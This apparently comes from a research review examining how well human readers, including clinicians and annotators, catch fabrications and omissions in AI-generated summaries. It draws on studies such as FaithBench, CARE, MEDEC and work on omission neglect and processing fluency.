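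Keyword search helps only if the source and the summary use the same words. A participant in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues searched a paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase from ChatGPT's response, and found the relevant passage only after removing the word "theory". Other participants' searches failed because the model had rephrased the source or because they couldn't remember its exact wording. Bao and colleagues built the highlighting tool for their *FaithBench* annotators because modern models rephrase so heavily.

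A failed search is also ambiguous. If a manager searches the clinic's record for "preferred" and finds nothing, the remark about patients' preferences may be made up, or the record may say that patients "liked the new tablet better". The manager has to read the rest of the record to find out. Supported claims are quicker to check, because the reader can stop at the passage that supports them.

Readers can find the right passage in the source and still miss an error. Some passages in *FaithBench* come from collections designed to trick models, for instance by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. If a summary credits one of them with the other's achievement, every phrase in the summary may still appear in the source. A reader who searches for the achievement will find it, but must check which person the source is describing to notice the error.

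Because checking every claim takes so much work, readers check the ones that look doubtful. Visani Scozzi and colleagues saw participants return to the source when a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors, made a bold statement without a reference, or merged two items of a list. These are reasonable cues, but a plausible error, such as 10 mg in place of 5 mg, produces none of them. Verification tools that link each claim to a passage are meant to reduce the work, so that readers can also check claims that don't look suspicious.

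### Disagreement among careful annotators

*FaithBench* shows that finding errors by comparing a summary with its source is difficult even when the source is short and the readers are specialists. Half of its passages were between 106 and 380 words long, and at least two annotators examined every summary. Before they discussed their differences, the annotators sometimes agreed no better than chance. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that even experienced professionals can miss such errors.

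Bao and colleagues had encouraged annotators to keep their judgments in these discussions if they were confident, so the improvement probably didn't come only from annotators giving in to each other. More likely, one annotator had overlooked something that another could point to in the passage. If so, a second reader can help even when the first has read carefully and has the source.

Discussion helped less with borderline cases. Agreement was 0.749 on the clear-cut categories, but fell to 0.679 when the researchers treated "benign" errors as a separate category, and to 0.582 when they separated "questionable" errors instead. These annotators had already discussed the cases, so many of the remaining disagreements were probably about what should count as an error.

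Readers may also not understand the source. In a trial run, the researchers removed many passages about European sports because they used terms the annotators didn't know. A manager who doesn't understand the clinic's record can't leave it out, and would need someone who does understand it.

A summary of the clinic's record could easily include a borderline case. According to the record, average readings had fallen by 6 points eight weeks after the switch. If a summary said that the new tablet "lowered" readings by 6 points, one careful reader might accept this as a normal paraphrase, while another might object that the record includes no claim that the tablet caused the fall. They would disagree even though both had understood the record correctly.

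## Do readers notice what has been left out?

According to the clinic's record, eleven patients fainted during the first week of the new treatment, but the summary omits this. A manager who reads only the summary might question the incorrect dose it lists, but would see no mention of fainting to question.

### Two records with the same summary

Imagine a second clinic whose record is identical except that nobody fainted. A model summarises both records, omits the fainting from the first, and so writes the same text twice. The text has an omission when it describes the first clinic and none when it describes the second. A manager who sees only the text cannot respond differently to the two cases. If the manager objects to that text with probability p, then the detection rate is p and the false-alarm rate is also p, so

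d′ = z(p) − z(p) = 0

A trusting manager might object 5% of the time and a suspicious one 90%, but neither can tell the two clinics apart. This result depends only on the evidence available, so it also holds for a pharmacist, a trained auditor or another language model. Training and warnings can change how often a reader objects (p), but not how well the reader can distinguish the two clinics (d′).

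The same argument applies to a fabrication that could have been true. If patients at another clinic had preferred the new tablet, an accurate summary of that clinic's record might match the false one word for word. But a fabrication gives readers a claim to compare with what they know, whereas they have to think of an omitted fact themselves.

The limit applies to identical summaries. When summaries vary, a reader who knows what such records usually contain can do better than chance. Suppose that 30 of 100 records about new drugs include a serious side effect, and that the model leaves it out half the time. Then 15 summaries mention a side effect, 15 wrongly omit one, and 70 have none to mention. A reader who knows these rates can set aside the 15 that mention a side effect and suspect the other 85, about 18% of which wrongly omit one. But nothing in those 85 summaries shows which. To catch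 all 15 omissions, the reader would also have to query the 70 summaries that left nothing out.

If the model omitted only one side effect in twenty, about 2% of the summaries that mention no side effect would have left one out. A reader would then have to open about 48 of those records to find each omission. Knowing such rates can help a reader decide whether to open the source, but it can't replace the source.

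### Gaps that leave a mark

Some omissions are visible in the text, most obviously when an expected heading has nothing under it. If every report from the clinic has a line for side effects, any reader would ask about a blank one, even without knowing the drug. A summary in ordinary prose has no such line, so readers need their own list of what should be there. A fixed heading also makes some errors easier to check. If a model wrongly fills the line with "none", a reader who has the record can check it.

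Visible gaps help language models too. Fox and colleagues describe AbsenceBench (Fu and colleagues, 2025), a test in which models compare an original document with an edited copy. Models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at finding insertions, on a measure that combines the share of changes a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Their scores on deletions were 56.9% lower on average. Much of that drop disappeared when a placeholder marked each deletion. Placeholders can't solve the problem in a real summary, because whoever inserts them must already know what is missing.

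A summary can also refer to something it never introduced. If the clinic's summary ended by mentioning "a review of the fainting episodes", most readers would wonder which episodes. These clues are easy to overlook when the surrounding text reads well. Fox and colleagues deleted an important finding from the examination section of a clinical note they had constructed, but left a reference to it in the doctor's assessment further down. The examination section read normally without the finding, and none of the automated checkers in their study flagged a problem.

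Radiologists do better with small gaps but still miss many. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2026) on word-level omissions that a reader can detect from the text itself. The twelve radiologists caught 61.8% of them on average, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%. Rates for missing facts would probably be lower, because a missing word often leaves a sentence that doesn't quite work, whereas the clinic's summary reads well without the fainting. It is also impossible to tell from catch rates alone whether the best radiologists were better at telling faulty text from sound text or just objected more often.

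### Omission neglect

When the text gives no clue that something is missing, readers can rely only on their knowledge of what such a document should include. Consumer psychologists have studied how often people use that knowledge unprompted. David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and their colleagues use the term "omission neglect" for when people fail to do this, overlook missing information and form strong opinions from the information they have.

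In a typical experiment, participants read a short description of a product that covers some important attributes and leaves out others, and then rate the product. Participants who notice the gap should give a cautious, moderate rating, while those who don't will rate the product as confidently as if the description were complete. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992) found that people who knew a lot about the type of product gave more moderate ratings when important attributes were missing, but less knowledgeable people tended not to. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2003) found that people overestimate the importance of the attributes they are told about. A manager who reads about average blood pressure may therefore treat blood pressure as the main thing to know about the tablet.

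Delay seems to make the problem worse. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Sansone (1991) found that people drew stronger conclusions about attributes missing from a product description when they judged the product later than when they judged it right after reading. This is probably because, as people forget the details of a description, they also forget what it left out.

An older experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) measured a similar effect. Participants saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems", and estimated how often each caused the failure. Those who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Going by the first group's estimates, the second group should have assigned 46.8% of failures to "all other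 problems". They assigned only 14.0%, even though most of them presumably knew that cars have ignition systems. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to missing branches.

People become more sensitive to omissions when they can compare the description with something else. In experiments by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (1997), the comparison was with another product that was described more fully. Kardes and colleagues (2006) found that people also do better when they consider their own criteria before reading. A manager could do this by writing down "dose, benefit, side effects, cost" before opening the clinic's summary.

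These experiments show a tendency and some conditions that weaken it, but they don't measure how often readers notice omissions in summaries. Most of them use a rating as indirect evidence that people noticed a gap, and a person can give a moderate rating for other reasons. People may also read product descriptions differently from work documents, since they expect sellers to be selective.

### What clinicians find with the source open

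Readers who have the source can check what a summary leaves out instead of guessing. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how many omissions clinicians find when they have the source, as part of testing a tool, also called CARE, that points omissions out. The tool uses a language model (GPT-5-mini) to rate how important each source sentence is and whether the summary covers it. It then highlights source sentences that seem important and missing, and flags summary sentences that the source doesn't appear to support.

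Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents in the spring of 2026. The documents were consultation transcripts and records of hospital stays, each with a summary by a language model (the project's standard model was Llama-3.3-70B, from 2024). The clinicians marked every source sentence they considered important but missing from the summary, then edited the summary. The researchers randomly assigned 37 of the 75 reviews to include CARE's flags.

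| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinicians marked themselves | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions marked by a clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Share of clinicians' marks that matched a true omission | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Sentences marked per document | 33.2 | 33.6 |
| Unsupported summary sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |

Fox and colleagues quote the 50.4% as the rate at which humans detect omissions. It comes from the reviews without flags and is the same in both versions of the paper, but the 79.0% is presented differently. Bedi and colleagues first described it as clinicians' omission detection with the tool's help. In the later version, they explain that it includes every omission CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician also marked it. The clinicians' own detection rose by only 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant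 (p = 0.08).

The clinicians marked only about half of the sentences that CARE flagged. The flags also didn't make the finished summaries measurably more complete. Editing reduced the omission rate, as measured by GPT-5, by about 12 percentage points with or without the flags. Some of the flags' apparent benefit therefore consisted of omissions that were on the screen but that clinicians overlooked or judged unimportant.

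Without flags, the three clinicians caught 70%, 63% and 20% of omissions, so even the 50.4% average could have been very different with another third reader. All three had co-authored the paper. They also worked under favourable conditions, with the source open, knowing to look for omissions, and spending over 11 minutes on each document. Fox and colleagues call the figure an optimistic upper bound.

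The clinicians also marked many sentences, an average of 33 per source. Judging by the review times and the collections the documents came from, the average source had roughly 80 to 90 sentences, so marking 33 at random would catch around 40% of the omissions. This estimate is rough because the documents varied in length, but it suggests that the clinicians did only moderately better than chance by the study's answer key.

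GPT-5 decided which sentences the answer key counted as true omissions, and it judged importance by whether a clinician's reference summary included the content. Clinicians disagree about what belongs in a summary, so many of the 85% of marks that didn't match the key may have been reasonable objections. Readers can identify a fabrication mainly by checking whether the source supports the statement. They also have to agree that an omitted fact mattered, so detection and false alarms are both harder to measure for omissions.

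### Do people miss omissions more than fabrications?

There is strong evidence that language models miss omissions more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues tested models as judges, giving each one the transcript of a consultation and a clinical note to check for problems. The researchers paired sound notes with copies containing one error, and measured how often a judge gave the flawed copy the lower score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Eight simple judge designs, all using a model from OpenAI's GPT family, ranked 79% to 94% of pairs correctly when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Two of the designs showed a similar gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model from Google, ranking 95% to 96% of pairs correctly for additions and alterations and 55% to 68% for omissions.

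Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge misses omissions because it looks for evidence about the statements in the note, and an omission leaves no statement to check. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and check each one against the note improved detection, while changing the judge's wording or scoring barely helped. The method that detected the most caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound ones, a d′ of about 1.2. That is much better than the d′ of 0.3 for one of the simple designs, but the method still missed most of the flawed notes.

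But judges that work from a list can be worse at finding additions and alterations. One that answered a checklist of about 25 items per consultation ranked 74% of those pairs correctly, fewer than any of the eight simple designs. Another, which checked about 62 facts per consultation, did better on omissions than on additions and alterations. So the gap probably depends on whether the check starts from the note or from the transcript. Neither approach works well when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. In those cases, the best simple design scored 53%, no better than chance, compared with 69% when the fact was missing from the whole note.

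People can check in either direction, so they don't necessarily share the models' weakness, and the available evidence doesn't show that they do. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians without flags marked 50.4% of omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the clinicians were asked to mark omissions, while their response to unsupported sentences was inferred from their edits. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch, which could remove an unsupported sentence without the clinician noticing that it was wrong.

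Physicians who use AI summaries also report omissions readily. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed comments by ten physicians in San Diego on 147 summaries of patients' notes. The physicians tried the tool, which ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, in August and September 2024. Forty-six comments were about missing information, 20 about confusing information and 5 about hallucinations or other errors. One physician pointed out that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which was in the notes. Another noticed that a summary described severe narrowing of a heart valve as "moderate".

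Kahl and colleagues state that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, but their data cannot test this. Nobody counted the errors that the physicians overlooked, so the 46 and the 5 are counts of complaints, not detection rates. The nine-to-one ratio may simply mean that the tool omitted far more than it invented. Some complaints may also reflect physicians' different needs, since those in emergency and primary care received summaries written to the same instructions. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (a few thousand words) at a time, and another 27 comments concerned technical limits of this kind. Newer models can handle far more text, so the mix of complaints might differ today.

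The most direct human comparison comes from a study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in replies to patients and had physicians edit them. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and objective errors. Fox's team rightly treats the contrast with its language-model judges as indicative only, since the models scored clinical notes rather than editing replies, and no human reader attempted the models' test. Only four of the replies contained errors, so one unusually obvious omission could hide a real difference in how often physicians catch the two kinds of error.

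A fair comparison would test the same people on omissions and fabrications of equal importance. Without the source, people would probably miss more omissions, because they can sometimes recognize a fabrication as implausible but can't detect an omission that leaves no trace in the summary. With the source, they could miss more of either kind, probably depending on whether they started from the summary or from the source.

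## Do professional reviewers do better?

Organisations that use AI to draft text often promise that a qualified person will check it. In medicine, AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. According to *One note in three* (2026), a study of three commercial scribes, the usual reassurance is that a clinician signs every note. The scribes drafted 565 notes from 142 consultations, and 31.3% had at least one error that two AI models had tried and failed to refute. Two clinicians checked 33 of these errors and upheld 32. The notes were unsigned drafts, so the reassurance depends on how many of the errors a clinician would catch before signing.

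A professional may know the field better than other readers, as a pharmacist knows normal starting doses. A professional may also know the case, as a doctor does when reading a note about a consultation they remember. The studies below suggest that knowledge of the field protects against errors less than people are usually told.

### Physicians editing replies to patients

The 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues mainly tested knowledge of the field. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors.

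| Error in the draft | Kind | Physicians who corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt name of a medication | Objective mistake | At most 7 of 20 |
| Outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination | Objective mistake | At most 7 of 20 |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission | At most 7 of 20 |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, treated as a stomach bug | Omission | 5 of 20 |

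Medical Economics gives an exact count only for the ketoacidosis reply, the only one it calls an omission. The blood-clot reply also seems to be an omission, because it left out an urgent warning. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and PCMedProject puts the average physician's miss rate at 66.6%. These figures imply that about seven physicians corrected each of the first three errors.

The difference between five and seven physicians is too small to show that omissions were harder to catch. A result of 5 out of 20 participants is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

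Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the draft and still left the error in. The same could happen with real patients, although clinicians may be more careful with them than in a simulation. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited most scribe notes before signing, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies and almost always had to edit those they did use.

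Of the 20 physicians, 90% considered the drafts trustworthy, 75% safe and 70% accurate. Only one corrected all four errors, so at least 14 physicians rated the drafts as safe and also sent a reply containing an error. Their opinion had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, but it is little evidence of whether they would notice an unsafe one.

These texts were drafted replies, so the results apply only indirectly to summaries. The physicians could compare each draft with the patient's message, but neither Medical Economics nor PCMedProject mentions whether they could also open the patient's chart. A chart might have helped with the misspelt medication, but it probably wasn't necessary for the ketoacidosis, since the child showed textbook signs. The published figures don't include a false-alarm rate, so d′ cannot be calculated.

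### Doctors judging notes from the text alone

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) asked two doctors to look for errors in clinical notes without giving them a chart or a transcript. The notes came from *MEDEC*, a collection for testing whether language models can find medical errors. Each note contains one planted error or none. The researchers made most of the notes from medical exam questions by writing a right or wrong answer into the patient's story. The rest were real notes from University of Washington hospitals, and medical students replaced a term in half of these with a similar but wrong one.

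In one note, a 23-year-old man collapses while pitching in a baseball game, and his doctor diagnoses aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The examination findings point instead to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Both doctors in the study caught this error.

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes given the correct verdict (accuracy) | 79.6% | 71.6% |
| Flawed notes flagged | about 81% | about 71% |
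| Flawed notes in which the doctor identified the wrong sentence as the error's location | not reported | not reported |
| Flawed notes in which the doctor located the error | about 66% | about 66% |
| Sound notes flagged | about 22% | about 28% |
| d′ | about 1.7 | about 1.1 |

Only the accuracy figures come directly from the paper. The other percentages are estimates based on its detection rates for five types of error and on the assumption that the doctors' 569 notes resembled the full test set, in which 51.3% of notes were flawed. Doctor 1 appears to have blamed the wrong sentence in about 15 of every 100 flawed notes, and Doctor 2 in about 5, judging by the gap between how often each doctor flagged a flawed note and how often they located its error.

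Accuracy per document differs from the share of errors caught, partly because it includes correct verdicts on notes without errors. A reviewer can also be right that a note contains an error but object to the wrong thing, as Doctor 1's results show.

The gap is wider still when a document has several errors, because catching any one of them is enough to flag it. Suppose a note has seven errors and a reader has a 20% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The reader's chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%, so they would flag most such notes while missing, on average, four errors in five. MEDEC avoids this problem by allowing at most one error per note, but real notes often have more.

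The two doctors did much better than the physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, but they had an easier task. Their only task was to find errors, about half the notes had one, and the text usually contained the evidence against it. In the real hospital notes, every planted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, whereas the 10 mg dose in the clinic's summary contradicts nothing else in it. MEDEC also tests only wrong statements, so its results don't show how well doctors notice omissions.

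Some of the doctors' apparent mistakes may have been reasonable. One note describes a 50-year-old woman with heartburn, fatigue and mild anaemia, whose doctor orders a stool test. The answer key lists an endoscopy instead. Doctor 2 accepted the note, while Doctor 1 objected that the woman needed HPV testing after an earlier cervical biopsy. The researchers marked both responses incorrect.

Ben Abacha and colleagues concluded that the doctors outperformed the language models of 2024. The doctors were more accurate, but OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) had a d′ between the two doctors' scores. It flagged about 95% of flawed notes and 62% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. Doctor 1 was better than the model at telling flawed notes from sound ones, despite flagging fewer of the flawed notes.

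### Correcting dictated notes

Human review has removed most of the serious errors in at least one setting. *For the record* reports that it reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*.

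The study covered 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two American health systems. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared all three versions with it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

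| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. The physicians' review cut the remainder by about half, from 41 to 21. *For the record* doesn't mention the transcriptionists, so a reader could easily credit the whole improvement to the clinician who signs. An AI scribe's draft usually goes straight to that clinician, so the reduction from the physicians' review is a closer comparison than the overall fall from 63.6% to 7.8%.

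Even that comparison is imperfect. The transcriptionists had already removed the easier errors, so physicians might have caught a larger share of the original 468. But the physicians had dictated the notes and could remember what they had meant to say, although half of them signed more than 23 hours after the text came back.

Many of the software's errors were also conspicuous. It turned "serial high resolution anoscopy" into "cereal high resolution anoscopy", and "lamotrigine therapy" into "layman will try therapy". A language model rarely writes such nonsense. Some of the software's errors were plausible, like those in AI summaries. It changed a patient's age from 17 to 70, and inserted a "no" that reversed a finding of biliary obstruction. Zhou and colleagues don't report separate correction rates for plausible and absurd errors, so it's unclear how much of the reviewers' success came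 from correcting the absurd ones.

In one case, a physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it. The signed note therefore read as an instruction to give the drug every four hours, whether or not the patient needed it.

Some physicians may barely have read their notes. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a row of question marks and underscores for the physician to replace. A reader doesn't need medical knowledge to notice these marks, but 16 signed notes (7.4%) still contained them. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

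The researchers' own error counts are probably too low. Two annotators independently checked 33 of the notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, though most of the disagreements concerned ordinary English words. Both were comparing the notes with a reliable transcript, so this also suggests that careful readers can miss many errors even with the source available.

Remembering the encounter should still help reviewers catch some errors that knowledge of the field cannot reveal. Fox and colleagues report that two of the three scribes in *One note in three* described a physical examination after telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. The doctor who made the call knows there was no examination. A specialist who reads the note a month later may know much more medicine but have no reason to doubt it, because an examination is a normal part of a consultation.

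### Errors in summaries that clinicians wrote

A fair test of AI summaries also compares them with summaries written by people, as Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) did in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records*. Seven doctors working in English general practice invented 70 patient records, each covering ten consultations. Between November 2023 and January 2024, GPT-4 and one of the doctors each summarised every record in about 100 words. Three doctors who had not written the record or the summary then rated both summaries, with the full record available.

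The raters reported 11 instances of incorrect information in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians' summaries. They labelled only one of these a hallucination. GPT-4 had written that a doctor increased a patient's diabetes medication because of "worsening control", but according to the record, the reason was that the patient was tolerating the lower dose. Someone reading only the summary would have little reason to suspect the error, because worsening control is a common reason to increase the dose.

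The similar counts suggest that replacing GPT-4 with a clinician would not have eliminated errors, but they don't show that the two kinds of summary were equally accurate. Nobody had planted errors or prepared a complete list of them, so the count omits any error that all three raters missed. If AI errors were harder to notice, the AI summaries could have contained more errors despite the similar counts.

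The raters also slightly preferred the clinicians' summaries, giving them an average of 7.39 out of 10, compared with 7.00 for GPT-4's. They found important omissions less often in GPT-4's summaries than in the clinicians', but found superfluous material more often. The raters weren't told who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the ratings. All seven doctors were also co-authors of the paper.

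Reviewers' expectations about AI could also affect how they look for errors. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers mentioned a "lack of mistakes" as a feature of summaries they suspected AI had written, and they associated bad grammar and missing words with human writing. Someone who takes polished prose as evidence of accuracy may check less carefully for errors such as a wrong dose.

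In the study by Shemtob and colleagues, access to the full record made checking possible, but the doctors who wrote summaries needed a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds to read and absorb each record before writing. Repeating that reading to check an AI summary would take up most of a standard ten-minute appointment in English general practice.

### Experience and the decision to check

Experienced reviewers may make fewer errors but still tend to follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

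| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. They had the image in front of them, much as a reviewer might have the source beside a summary. But the experiment tested a single judgement about an image, so it can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch errors in text.

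Professional reviewers also have to decide whether to check at all. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. The 56 who used generative AI for documentation at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT, said they checked an average of 70% of its outputs line by line. Nearly two thirds had encountered an error that could have affected a patient's care.

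Users who trusted AI more reported checking less (a correlation of −0.31). The survey can't show whether trust made them check less, or whether people who checked less saw fewer errors and so kept their trust. The 70% is also self-reported, and people may overstate how often they do something their job requires. Even if it is accurate, users skip the line-by-line check on almost a third of the outputs they are responsible for.

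All of these studies tested health workers, so they are only indirect evidence about lawyers, journalists and analysts. The difference between knowing a field and knowing a case probably matters in those professions too. A lawyer who attended a hearing may notice that a summary attributes a statement to the wrong witness. A more senior lawyer who wasn't there would need the transcript to catch the error, because either witness could plausibly have said it.

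## Do fluent writing and a confident tone make errors harder to see?

The clinic's summary is fluent, and it states the wrong dose as confidently as the correct number of patients. A language model can write false sentences as fluently and confidently as true ones, so neither quality is good evidence that a statement is right, though readers may treat both as evidence. Fluent writing can also be tentative. "The starting dose may have been 10 mg" is as easy to read as "The starting dose was 10 mg", but less confident. There is fairly good evidence that a confident tone makes people believe a text more. The evidence about fluency is weaker, partly because the classic experiments varied colours and fonts rather than the writing.

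### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in information. On the standard account, people who can't tell from memory whether a statement is true treat ease of processing as a sign that it is. Much of the support comes from studies of repetition. People process a statement more easily when they have seen or heard it before, and are then more likely to believe it.

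Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied how easy statements were to read without repeating any of them. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background in colours that were either easy or harder to read. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as they would have by guessing, and the easier ones significantly more often than that.

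The effect of colour was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 for repetition in a meta-analysis of 70 studies (Dechêne and colleagues, 2010). Because the colours were unrelated to whether the statements were true, the result looks like a change in the readers' threshold, in signal detection terms, with an easy-to-read colour making them accept somewhat more statements, whether true or false.

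People can learn to interpret ease differently. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate ease with falseness, which reversed the usual effect. The reversal was easier to produce with colour contrast than with repetition.

Learning to distrust fluent writing would not much help a manager who has been misled by polished summaries. Language models write nearly everything fluently, whether it is right or wrong, so the manager would end up distrusting almost every sentence, including the true ones. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had online workers check 900 texts, 720 of them written by models available in 2023. The workers marked grammar or spelling errors in about 1% of the texts and factual errors in about 6%.

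### Hard-to-read fonts

Readers might be more careful when text is harder to read. Song and Schwarz (2008) tested this in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, using questions like the one about Moses and the Ark. In two experiments, participants who read the questions in a hard-to-read font noticed the wrong name more often than those who read them in a clear font.

Participants who read the difficult font also gave fewer correct answers to a question that contained no error. Song and Schwarz explain both results by saying that the font made people less willing to rely on the first answer that came to mind, which helps when that answer is wrong and hurts when it is right. The font may therefore have made participants warier in general without helping them tell a misleading question from a sound one.

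Later studies cast doubt on the broader idea that difficult fonts make people think harder. Much of that work used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled data from 16 experiments and found no evidence that hard-to-read fonts improved scores. Thompson and colleagues (2013) also found no relationship between ease of reading and analytical thinking.

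These studies undermine the most natural explanation for Song and Schwarz's result, though they don't directly refute the result itself, because solving a puzzle is a different task from noticing a wrong name. They also give little reason to expect that a manager would catch the 10 mg dose if the clinic printed its summaries in an awkward font. Legibility is only one source of fluency. A summary can also be easy to read because it has short sentences, familiar words and a clear order, and changing the font doesn't affect these.

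### Clear prose that looks like expertise

*LLM or Human?* is closer to everyday summary reading because its texts were abstracts of real machine-learning papers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, either wrote an abstract from the full paper or edited the original. Of the 69 readers, 33 had to guess who had written each abstract, and they did no better than chance. More than 80% of the readers had a doctorate or equivalent, or were working towards one.

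The readers' explanations show that style is an unreliable guide to who wrote an abstract. One reader described a fully machine-written abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher" with a clear understanding of the problem. Another took complicated phrases in a human-written abstract as a sign of a language model. According to *LLM or Human?*, readers who had to guess the authorship concentrated on stylistic clues, while readers who already knew it paid more attention to whether an abstract reported numbers and results. That comparison is suggestive at best, because it rests on written comments that a language model sorted into themes and one researcher checked.

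Readers who knew who or what wrote each abstract rated the clarity of fully machine-written ones at 1.04 on a scale from −2 to 2, and human-written ones at 0.98, a difference that was not significant. Even a small model could therefore write abstracts that readers found about as clear as those of published researchers.

But the experiment did not measure whether readers caught errors. The abstracts contained no planted errors, and readers had no papers to compare them with. The reader who praised the "well educated researcher" may have been reading an accurate abstract. The comment shows that fluent text can create an impression of expertise. That impression might discourage checking, but the comment does not show that it did here.

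### Assertive text and the errors people flagged

Hosking and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on tone. They suspected that people who mark errors in model-written text are influenced by how it sounds, so they had models write in different styles and compared how many errors ordinary readers found with how many they found themselves.

The researchers had five models from 2023 or earlier, including Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B, summarise a news article, write a product description from a specification, and answer a how-to question. Before each request, they could insert a hidden instruction to write in one of four styles: cautious, as if the model didn't know the topic; authoritative and persuasive; simple, as if for a child; or technical, as if from an expert. Separate ratings of the outputs confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended.

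This produced 1,500 outputs. Workers on Prolific answered yes or no to whether each output contained various kinds of error. They could see the original request, including the full news article for summarisation tasks, but not the hidden instructions. For factual errors, the researchers told them to check claims with Wikipedia or Google.

A change of style might also change how many errors a model makes, so the three researchers annotated 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true rates. In the table, an "inconsistency" is where the output misrepresents information in the request, which for a news summary means a statement unfaithful to the article.

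| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: workers | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The workers reported fewer errors than the researchers in every style, and the gap was largest for assertive text. They also ranked the styles in the wrong order. They flagged cautious outputs as containing a factual error about three times as often as assertive ones, but the researchers' annotations put cautious outputs at only half as likely to contain one.

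Workers flagged factual errors in assertive text at about 9% of the researchers' rate, compared with 57% for cautious text. These ratios compare totals and don't show whether the workers and researchers flagged the same outputs, so they are not detection rates. Several workers judged each output and the researchers used the majority verdict, so an output counted as sound if only one worker in four spotted an error. Individual workers may have caught considerably more errors than the totals suggest.

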